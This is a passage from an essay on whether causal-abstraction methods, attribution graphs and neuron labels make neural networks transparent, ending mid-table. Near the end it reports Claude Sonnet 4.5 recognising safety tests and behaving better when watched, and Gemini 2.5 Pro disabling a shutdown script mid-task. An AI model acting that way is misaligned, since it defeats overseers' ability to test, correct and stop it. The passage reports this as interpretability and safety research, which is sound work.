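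Other philosophers think Newman's objection proves less than it seems to. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations with the right structure exist, which is little more than knowing how many objects there are. On the second, we know a great deal, because we know how particular relations are structured and lack only the knowledge of which objects they link. Votsis goes further in *Is Structure Not Enough?* and argues that the charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. Either way, P should not accept the claim that a model has the same structure as N unless the person making it has said which relation between the parts of N they mean.

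### Where is a network's structure?

Structuralists also have to explain how a physical thing can have a mathematical structure, since a population of rabbits, for example, is not a set with relations defined on it. Patrick Suppes proposed that models match the structure of the data scientists collect, but then it is unclear how a model can be about rabbits and not just about counts of rabbits. Others hold that the target itself has a structure. Nguyen and Frigg reply that it may have several, depending on how one describes it, and that Newman's objection then returns.

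A network seems to escape this puzzle because it is already mathematical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the implementation of an algorithm as a relation between two mathematical objects. To claim that a brain implements an algorithm, a scientist first has to describe the brain mathematically, and may describe it badly, whereas a network's file already contains the mathematical description.

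That solves only half of the puzzle, because one file can have several structures. The ten-fold network is both a series of ten folds and a row of 1,024 straight pieces. Or suppose two hidden units hold the numbers 9 and −1. Half their sum is 4 and half their difference is 5, and anyone who knows 4 and 5 can recover 9 and −1. The file doesn't determine which pair P should treat as the network's parts.

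The relation between the parts is easier to settle. P wants to know how N works, so the relevant relation is causal, meaning that changing one part changes another. This relation is "founded" in Carnap's sense because researchers can change a part and observe what happens.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers have turned this idea into a method called *causal abstraction*. They write both the network and the proposed explanation as *causal models*, which consist of variables and a rule for calculating each variable from others. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and setting its value by hand. An explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have matching effects.

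The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a small network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the total right. It has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3. A researcher guesses that the network first adds a and b, keeps c separate, and then adds the two results:

S = a + b, w = c, total = S + w

The researcher also guesses that L3 holds S. The test has four steps:

1. Run the explanation on 1, 3 and 5. S is 4 and the total is 9.
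2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. S is 9 and the total is 15.
3. Run it on 1, 3 and 5 again, but replace the 4 with the 9 from the other run. The total is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network by copying the value of L3 from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 3 and 5.

If the network's output changes to 14, the researcher has some evidence for both guesses. If the network instead added b and c first, the swap would replace 3 + 5 with 5 + 6, and the total would be 1 + 11 = 12. Both orders of addition give 9 and 15 in ordinary runs, so only the swap can distinguish them. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts.

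In the general definition, τ translates states of the network N into states of the model M, and ω translates interventions on N into interventions on M. The match is exact if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running N with i) = result of running M with ω(i)

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a match of this kind does not locate the model's variables in the network. A *constructive* abstraction locates them by assigning each variable its own group of units, setting aside the units that play no part, and giving a rule for reading each variable's value from its group.

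Trained networks rarely keep one variable per group of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that looks at two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Psychologists would expect it to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two answers. Researchers could not find units that held these two intermediate answers, but they found the answers after *rotating* a layer's activations, which means describing the same activity along different axes, much as 9 and −1 can be described by half their sum and half their difference.

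Even a rotation can mislead, however. Imagine an adding network with just two hidden units, which pass on their weighted sums unchanged:

h₁ = a + b + c, h₂ = a + b − c, output = h₁

This network adds all three numbers at once and never uses h₂. But half the sum of the two units is a + b, and half their difference is c. Apart from scale and sign, this redescription is a rotation by 45 degrees. For 1, 3 and 5, h₁ is 9 and h₂ is −1, so S = 4 and w = 5. If the researcher replaces the 4 with 9 and converts back to the original units, h₁ becomes 14, h₂ becomes 4, and the output is 14. The two-step explanation correctly predicts the output for this swap and every other one, although the network has no second step in which it adds c. If P deleted h₂, the network would still add perfectly, but its hidden layer would no longer contain a + b.

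Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same oddity. One part computes the whole answer in a single step, while another compares the first pair and has no effect on the output. With a suitable translation, the circuit implements the three-comparison algorithm. They accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, since the translation gives a researcher perfect control of the circuit, but they doubt that the algorithm is a good explanation of how the circuit succeeds.

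### When the mapping does the work

If researchers may redescribe each layer's activations using any reversible transformation, however complicated, and not just rotations, Newman's objection comes back almost in full. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with such transformations allowed and under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The network must be big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activity that leads to it. There may be infinitely many possible inputs, but it must be possible to list them one by one, as with sentences or digital images.

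The assumptions suggest why such a transformation exists. Since each input leaves its own pattern in a layer, the transformation can work like a lookup table. It can assign to the pattern left by 1, 3 and 5 whatever intermediate value the algorithm calls for. For each swap, it can supply a pattern from which the later layers produce the required answer. The relation is fixed here, unlike in Newman's argument, but choosing the parts freely is enough to make the algorithm match the network.

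Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older dispute in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, claims that a physical system implements a program are trivial. Defenders of the idea that minds are computational answered that the mapping must preserve cause-and-effect relations. The theorem shows that this requirement alone is not strict enough for networks.

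The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most complex transformations reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy in networks with random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of language networks, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The table gives the results for a network with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training.

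| Transformation of the activations | Match with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Linear, such as a rotation | Close to perfect only once the network is fully trained |
| Non-linear, with one or two layers | Perfect later in training |
| Non-linear, with eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

An untrained network has no procedure for choosing between Juana and Kristi. The researchers trained the eight-layer transformation, itself a network, to make the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts, so the transformation must have supplied the procedure. Pairing the algorithm with this transformation is like pairing the one-line model "approve good applicants" with a key that translates "good" into several million weights.

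Sutter and colleagues conclude that without an assumption about how networks store information, researchers have no principled way to balance the accuracy of a mapping against its complexity. P does have one reason to prefer simple mappings, because a mapping is part of the key, and a key that P cannot follow makes nothing transparent. But this reason concerns what P can follow rather than how N works, so a simple mapping can still be wrong, as the adding network with the idle unit shows.

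Many researchers allow only linear mappings because they believe that networks store information linearly. The table gives this some support, since the linear match improved as the network learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't make it rigorous. Geiger and colleagues cite exceptions in small networks that repeat sequences of symbols and record a symbol's position by the size of a pattern, not its direction. In 2025 they knew of no large pretrained language network that stored a causal variable non-linearly. Restricting the mappings therefore seems a sensible working rule, though it will sometimes hide real structure.

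Another way to detect a lookup table is to fix the mapping and then test it on cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with entirely new names, it did badly. Geiger and colleagues think that generalising to new kinds of cases separates explanations worth having from merely correct ones. For example, a child who really compares two pairs and then compares the answers should also cope when arrows replace the faces in the pictures. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how a network would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison with a different currency.

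This seems the better reply, because it doesn't rely on a guess about how networks store information. But the new cases have to differ in kind from the old ones, because Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on unseen inputs of the same kind, even in untrained networks. New inputs also wouldn't expose the mistake about the two-unit adder, because the wrong explanation predicts every output correctly.

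### Counting rival explanations

Sutter and colleagues' theorem depends on very complicated mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations that use much simpler mappings, in networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can compute XOR in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then see whether either holds.

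The team searched in two ways. In the first search, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and then for logical steps that fit the activity of each circuit's units. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In the second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

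As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

These totals overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as rivals even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different sets of units, so many of the 45,543 may differ only in detail. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so an intermediate step can only sort four cases into two groups, and quite different algorithms will often agree by coincidence. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical tasks at once, though there was no clear further drop beyond four tasks.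 But the main result needs only two rivals, and the team found two different algorithms that both passed every swap in one network. A network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones also had 3,209 working circuits in its last few small layers alone.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that there can be more than one way to match even a single algorithm to a single network.

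Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They also recount a dispute among researchers who locate variables by swapping. Critics warned in 2023 that a swap can misrepresent the mechanism by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Defenders replied that the explanation still let them predict and control the network. That is a good answer for someone who needs only control. But P asked how N works, and "it adds a and b first" is a different answer from "it adds all three at once", even if both give P the same control.

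### Dead salmon

Some explanations fit a network well even though the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance, and it did not correct for this.

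The paper collects similar results from networks with random weights. Heat maps of images can look just as plausible after someone scrambles the weights. *Sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, have found seemingly meaningful features in untrained transformers. A meaningful-looking feature is therefore weak evidence that training put it there. But these results don't show that such features are illusions in trained networks, because text and images have patterns of their own, and some of them survive a pass through random layers.

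The obvious safeguard is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B random copies give scores T₁, …, T_B and the trained network scores T, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to *probes*, simple formulas that predict some fact from a layer's activations. Probes of every layer of the language network BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity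 their names produced in a Pythia network. The embeddings alone, before any further layer, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

The comparison with random copies takes little effort and would have immediately exposed the problem with the eight-layer transformations, which matched untrained networks just as well. But the paper calls this test a low bar. P can use it to check whether a finding has something to do with training, but not to choose between two explanations that both pass.

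### Asking questions that separate the rivals

To deal with rivals, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends its test of surrogates, which compares a model's answers to causal questions with the network's own. Researchers declare in advance how much each question counts (μ), which kinds of explanation they will allow (E), and how they measure error (D). The best explanation is then the e in E with the lowest average error:

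L(e) = average over questions q, weighted by μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

If only one explanation has the lowest error, the task is *identifiable*. If several do, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their program found. Interchange accuracy fits this scheme. The questions are swaps, each wrong output counts as an error of 1, and the accuracy is 1 − L.

The paper's example is a tiny network whose input, X, is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each candidate explanation keeps some of the units and treats the others as stuck at 0.

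| Units in the explanation | Ordinary runs | X is 0, but someone sets A to 1 | X is 0, but someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B only | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |
| Neither | Wrong when X is 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

Ordinary runs can't distinguish between the first three explanations, but two extra questions, one about A and one about B, rule out all but the correct one. This is an example of *overdetermination*, where each of several pathways would be enough by itself, and asking more questions can resolve it. When many explanations fit only because the researchers allowed such flexible ones, as with the lookup tables, the researchers need to allow fewer explanations.

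In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rivals, and the paper treats finding them as an open problem. The scheme can't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour a theory they already prefer, but it does let readers see the choice, which is better than leaving the key unstated. The paper also excludes studies of what people understand. P's ability to follow an explanation enters only through E, and only if researchers decide to rule out anything too complicated.

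### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists with several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simpler one, or the one that explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who recommended compact proofs in *Evaluating Explanations*, want researchers to rank explanations of networks by such *explanatory virtues*. These include simplicity and unification, the ability to explain many cases with one account.

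Choosing the simpler explanation gives the right result for the two-unit adder, which swaps could not do. "It adds all three numbers" needs one intermediate variable, while "it adds a and b, keeps c, and then adds c" needs two. The simpler explanation also makes it obvious that P could delete h₂.

For the network with two copies of X, the simplest explanations left after ordinary runs are "A only" and "B only", and both are false. They are also mirror images, so no preference for simplicity could decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the example to argue that virtues cannot always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a completely different account. It seems wiser to use interventions to eliminate as many rivals as possible before preferring the simplest explanation left.

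Virtues can also conflict. McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition does well on unification, but only by leaving out steps that P would want to know about.

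## Do such models work for large language models?

It is hard to find even one explanation of a large language model, let alone choose between several. Despite its name, a large language model is here the thing to be modelled. It is usually a transformer with billions of weights that predicts how a text continues. Nobody can run it on every possible input, and nobody knows beforehand which procedures it has learned.

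Such a network handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to that list. Attention steps carry information from one token's list to another's. These steps alternate with layers of hidden units, which researchers usually call *neurons*. A neuron takes one token's list as input and, if it becomes active, adds a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to that list.

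### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious way to model a language network, labelling each neuron with whatever activates it, looked unpromising because many neurons seemed *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language networks looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two attempts to interpret them in 2023. At Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, a rater scored the neurons of a small language network from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata's own project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

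The leading explanation was *superposition*. As Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

A tiny example shows how this could work. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about cats, taxes or violins. It could use these pairs:

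cats = (1, 0), taxes = (−0.5, 0.87), violins = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, the pairs point in three directions 120 degrees apart. A later unit can check for cats by multiplying the recorded pair by the pair for cats, number by number, and adding the products. A text about cats gives 1, while texts about taxes or violins give −0.5, which an on-off unit turns into zero. The checks for taxes and violins work the same way. The scheme fails for a text about all three subjects, because the pairs add up to (0, 0), but such texts are rare. Someone who looked only at the first number would see it change for all three subjects and could make little sense of it.

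If large networks work like this, labels for single neurons will mislead people. Directions would be worth labelling instead, but the network's file doesn't list them.

### A second network with readable parts

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons of the first, using parts that people might find easier to read. They call it a *cross-layer transcoder* and its units *features*. It works in three steps:

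1. At each layer, every feature reads the original network's list of numbers for the current token and computes a weighted sum. If the sum is below a threshold, the feature stays at zero.
2. The active features from that layer and all earlier ones together predict what the original neurons in that layer add to the list.
3. Training adjusts the transcoder's weights to reduce the total of

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

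Here y is what the neurons in a layer actually add, ŷ is the prediction, and the sum runs over all layers. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty makes the features *sparse*, which means that only about a hundred are active for any one token, although the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial network, had 30 million features.

This formula has no term for meaning. Sparse features are often easy to label, but researchers have to check this, and similar programs have found features that look meaningful even in untrained networks. Researchers also choose the number of features. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compared this choice to a knob that changes the resolution. Fewer features give a coarser picture that is easier to understand.

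The features can then replace the neurons, while attention works as before. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a *replacement model*. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research network, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. This result is better than it looks beside the loan tree's 93 per cent, because the team left out the easy cases and used only prompts on which the original network was right but less than 80 per cent confident. Still, the replacement's predictions often differ from the original's, and its errors can build up from layer to layer.

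### From features to a graph

To explain a single output, the team corrects the replacement model for that prompt. At every layer and token, they calculate the difference between what the neurons added and what the features predicted, and add it back as a fixed *error term*. They also hold attention at its values from the original run. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original model.

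The exact match is not by itself evidence that the local replacement works the way the network does. If every feature were switched off, the error terms, which stand for whatever the features missed, would supply everything the neurons contributed, and the match would still be exact. Ameisen and colleagues say that the local replacement may use different mechanisms from the network. They compare it to an approximation of a curve that fits near one point and drifts away elsewhere.

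From the local replacement they draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the strength

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection for this prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its weighted sum. If s has an activation of 3 and w is 0.5, the arrow contributes 1.5, and two further arrows of 0.8 and −0.3 would bring the sum to 2. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in. The graph can therefore show that something unexplained affected the answer, but not where it came from.

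One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer network completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that favour the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that favour "DAG". To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen features' activations in the original network. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features that favour "DA", as expected from the graph. The word "National" has hardly any effect in the graph. The researchers suspect it matters mainly by directing attention, which their method takes as given.

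Another graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the sum ends in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of them puts it near 92. Together they give 95. The results of suppressing features only partly matched this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the network output 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, though two sixes should have given 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

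The same example includes a good piece of surrogative reasoning. One might expect a single feature to detect that two digits add up to 5. Suppose the first digit x contributes f(x) to the feature's sum and the second digit y contributes g(y), and the feature is active when the total is above zero. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

f(1) + g(4) > 0 and f(2) + g(3) > 0

But f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4) have the same combined total as f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3), so at least one of the first two must also be above zero. The feature would then respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Detecting a sum therefore takes an intermediate step, and the team found features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a 6 plus a 9. The argument holds for any unit that applies a threshold to a sum of separate contributions, whether in the transcoder or the network.

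However, the graphs are hard to read because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method did this well enough. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, only about 25 per cent of prompts yield a satisfying insight.

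P, the person who wants to understand the network, would therefore see a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. The diagram simplifies a pruned graph of a corrected copy of the network, and each step leaves something out. It also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections that hold for all prompts, but many of the strongest link features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect. Giving more weight to features that are often active together made the results easier to read, though the team doesn't consider this a full solution.

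### Are the neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread the early evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in an image network called InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread across neurons that detect dogs. They took this for superposition, in which the dog neurons would also carry information about cars that later layers could recover. Cammarata later re-examined the network and found that nothing in the later layers uses that combination of neurons.

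InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in its architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. After architectural improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, individual neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

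For language networks, Cammarata's main evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some poles that appear to mix unrelated jobs make sense once one knows how they developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

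Cammarata admits that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Two people who agree about everything this neuron does could still differ on whether it has one job or three.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* network, which uses only some groups of neurons for each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those groups, the network's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, another AI system could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per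 cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because most of it is unrelated to what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, a simulation based on the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neurons. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Other researchers had reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a network as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the network's list of numbers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases,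 a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The paper also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, contrary to the common view that each layer has its own code.

Size complicates this good news. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, extended the test by Tigges and colleagues to 23 networks, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest network to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per token, so a larger network may be cleaner in proportion while giving P far more to read.

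### Given parts or constructed parts?

The two camps disagree about what the parts of a model should denote. A label on a neuron denotes something already in the network's file, whereas a transcoder's feature belongs to the surrogate and denotes something in the network only through a key that pairs it with a pattern across many numbers.

Neurons make it easier for researchers to check one another's work. Shone and Dunlap describe neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and anyone can download the network and examine the same neuron. Two teams that train separate transcoders may get different features, so if their labels differ, it can be hard to tell whether they disagree or are describing different things.

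There is also a mathematical reason to treat neurons as more than an arbitrary way of dividing up a network's activity. The network applies an on-off step to its neurons, and applying that step to another description of the same activity can give a different result. For example, the earlier pair of units, 9 and −1, can be redescribed as 4 and 5 (half their sum and half their difference). Applied to the units, the step turns 9 and −1 into 9 and 0. Applied to 4 and 5, it changes nothing, and converting back gives 9 and −1.

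This does not show that each step of a learned procedure has its own neuron. In the network that compared two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues found the intermediate answers only after redescribing a whole layer. Constructed parts can still be useful in an explanation. Temperature, for example, isn't one of the parts of a glass of water, but it helps explain boiling. Cammarata could reply that temperature replaces countless molecules with one number, while researchers usually give a feature dictionary more features than the network has neurons. The features are justified only if they shorten the description of each output, and the result from Arora and colleagues suggests that they often may not.

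In practice, the choice between neurons and features is less stark than the essays suggest. Ameisen and colleagues say the rest of their method would also work with neurons in place of features and would still give useful insights. It seems sensible to start with neurons, which need no extra training, and to construct new parts where neurons give a long or inaccurate account. Researchers can test either kind of part by changing it in the original network and checking whether the model predicted the effect.

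### Labels and explanations

Several researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best networks work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the first analysis of the modular-addition network, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

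Hilton's earlier post, *AlgZoo* (2026), makes the standard clearer. It presents a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights and constants each. The largest that the Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 of these. The next largest on which it has spent substantial effort has 432, and the Center failed to understand it as fully. Hilton thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones.

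Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could know the job titles of nine in ten of the bank's employees and still not know how the bank decides on a loan. Explaining a network requires both labelling what its parts are concerned with and showing how they work together to produce the output.

Even a good label for part of a network can miss what that part does. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe helps to produce the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. To find out what a neuron contributes, Shone and Dunlap used the *J-lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts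 that a network represents in its middle layers. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but its contribution looks fairly simple.

When a network adds 36 and 59, P could not learn from a list of labels such as "ends in 6", "ends in 9" and "about 92" that the network handles the last digit separately from the size of the sum. The arrows in the graph show this, and suppressing parts of the network provides some evidence for it. It is even harder to understand how a network recalls facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a network get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so P could interpret them one by one but would still have to work out how they combine. In the network that Tigges and colleagues studied, P might have to consider up to 320 neurons per layer for every token, even after switching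 off the weak ones.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one reason for studying a network's mechanisms was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations before anyone observes it. Labels are a weak basis for that. A label drawn from ordinary text, like a snapshot of one robin, may say little about what a neuron does on text of a very different kind.

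### Narrower aims

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable proxy task for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It had judged them mostly by how accurately a given number of active features reproduced a network's activity, but nobody could say what an error of a given size meant for understanding the network. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers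 had hidden in a network, but less useful once researchers know what they want to study.

Simple methods had meanwhile done well. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 0 per cent, because the network often recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. Researchers subtracted a single direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better. DeepMind's team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. The team read the network's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so the researchers did not need to examine the network's internal workings.

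These results are useful, but they address narrower questions than P's. Subtracting a direction changes what the network does but does not show the steps it takes to recognise a test. The Gemini experiment explains the behaviour in terms of instructions and priorities. That may be all someone worried about shutdown needs to know, but it does not reveal the mechanism.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for work that researchers can check on today's networks. His team does not call full reverse-engineering useless, and concedes that it might succeed with more time. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

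The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a focus on measured performance will displace understanding, because only work that beats simpler methods on a benchmark will continue. The risk is real, but it depends on the task. In one exercise that DeepMind's team recommends as an example to follow, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a network, and others who did not know the goal had to find it. Finding it requires learning something about the network.

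Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year has turned to work that could help with safety now or within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out the steps. The trick that worked on Gemini may therefore work less often, which makes methods for looking inside networks more valuable, even if nobody has a complete model of them.

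Neurons have already helped with questions of this narrower kind. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also examined networks that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden.

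## Transparent to whom, and how would one tell?

The people who learned something from a network's neurons in these studies were specialists. Even an excellent model can be clear to a specialist and useless to someone else. The trigonometric formula for modular addition, for example, is clear to a mathematician but not to someone who doesn't know what a cosine is.

Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person at a time, and the question about P and N is what a particular person can do with a model. A claim that a network is transparent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

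The purpose matters as much as the person. Take the linear formula that LIME produced for the loan applicant:

score ≈ 55.5 + 1 × (income − 45) − 0.25 × (debts − 50)

An applicant who can do algebra can work out from the formula that earning $4,000 more and cutting debts from 50 to 44 per cent of income should be enough, since the score would be about 61. One who can't needs someone to explain this in words. Even an engineer who is good at algebra can't learn from the formula which layer is at fault. But whether the formula describes the network correctly doesn't depend on who reads it.

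### Who asks what at the bank

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) works through these differences for a loan-scoring system much like the invented bank's. The paper combines a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues with four questions based on the work of David Marr, who studied how people and animals see.

| Person | Needs to know, for example | Question |
|---|---|---|
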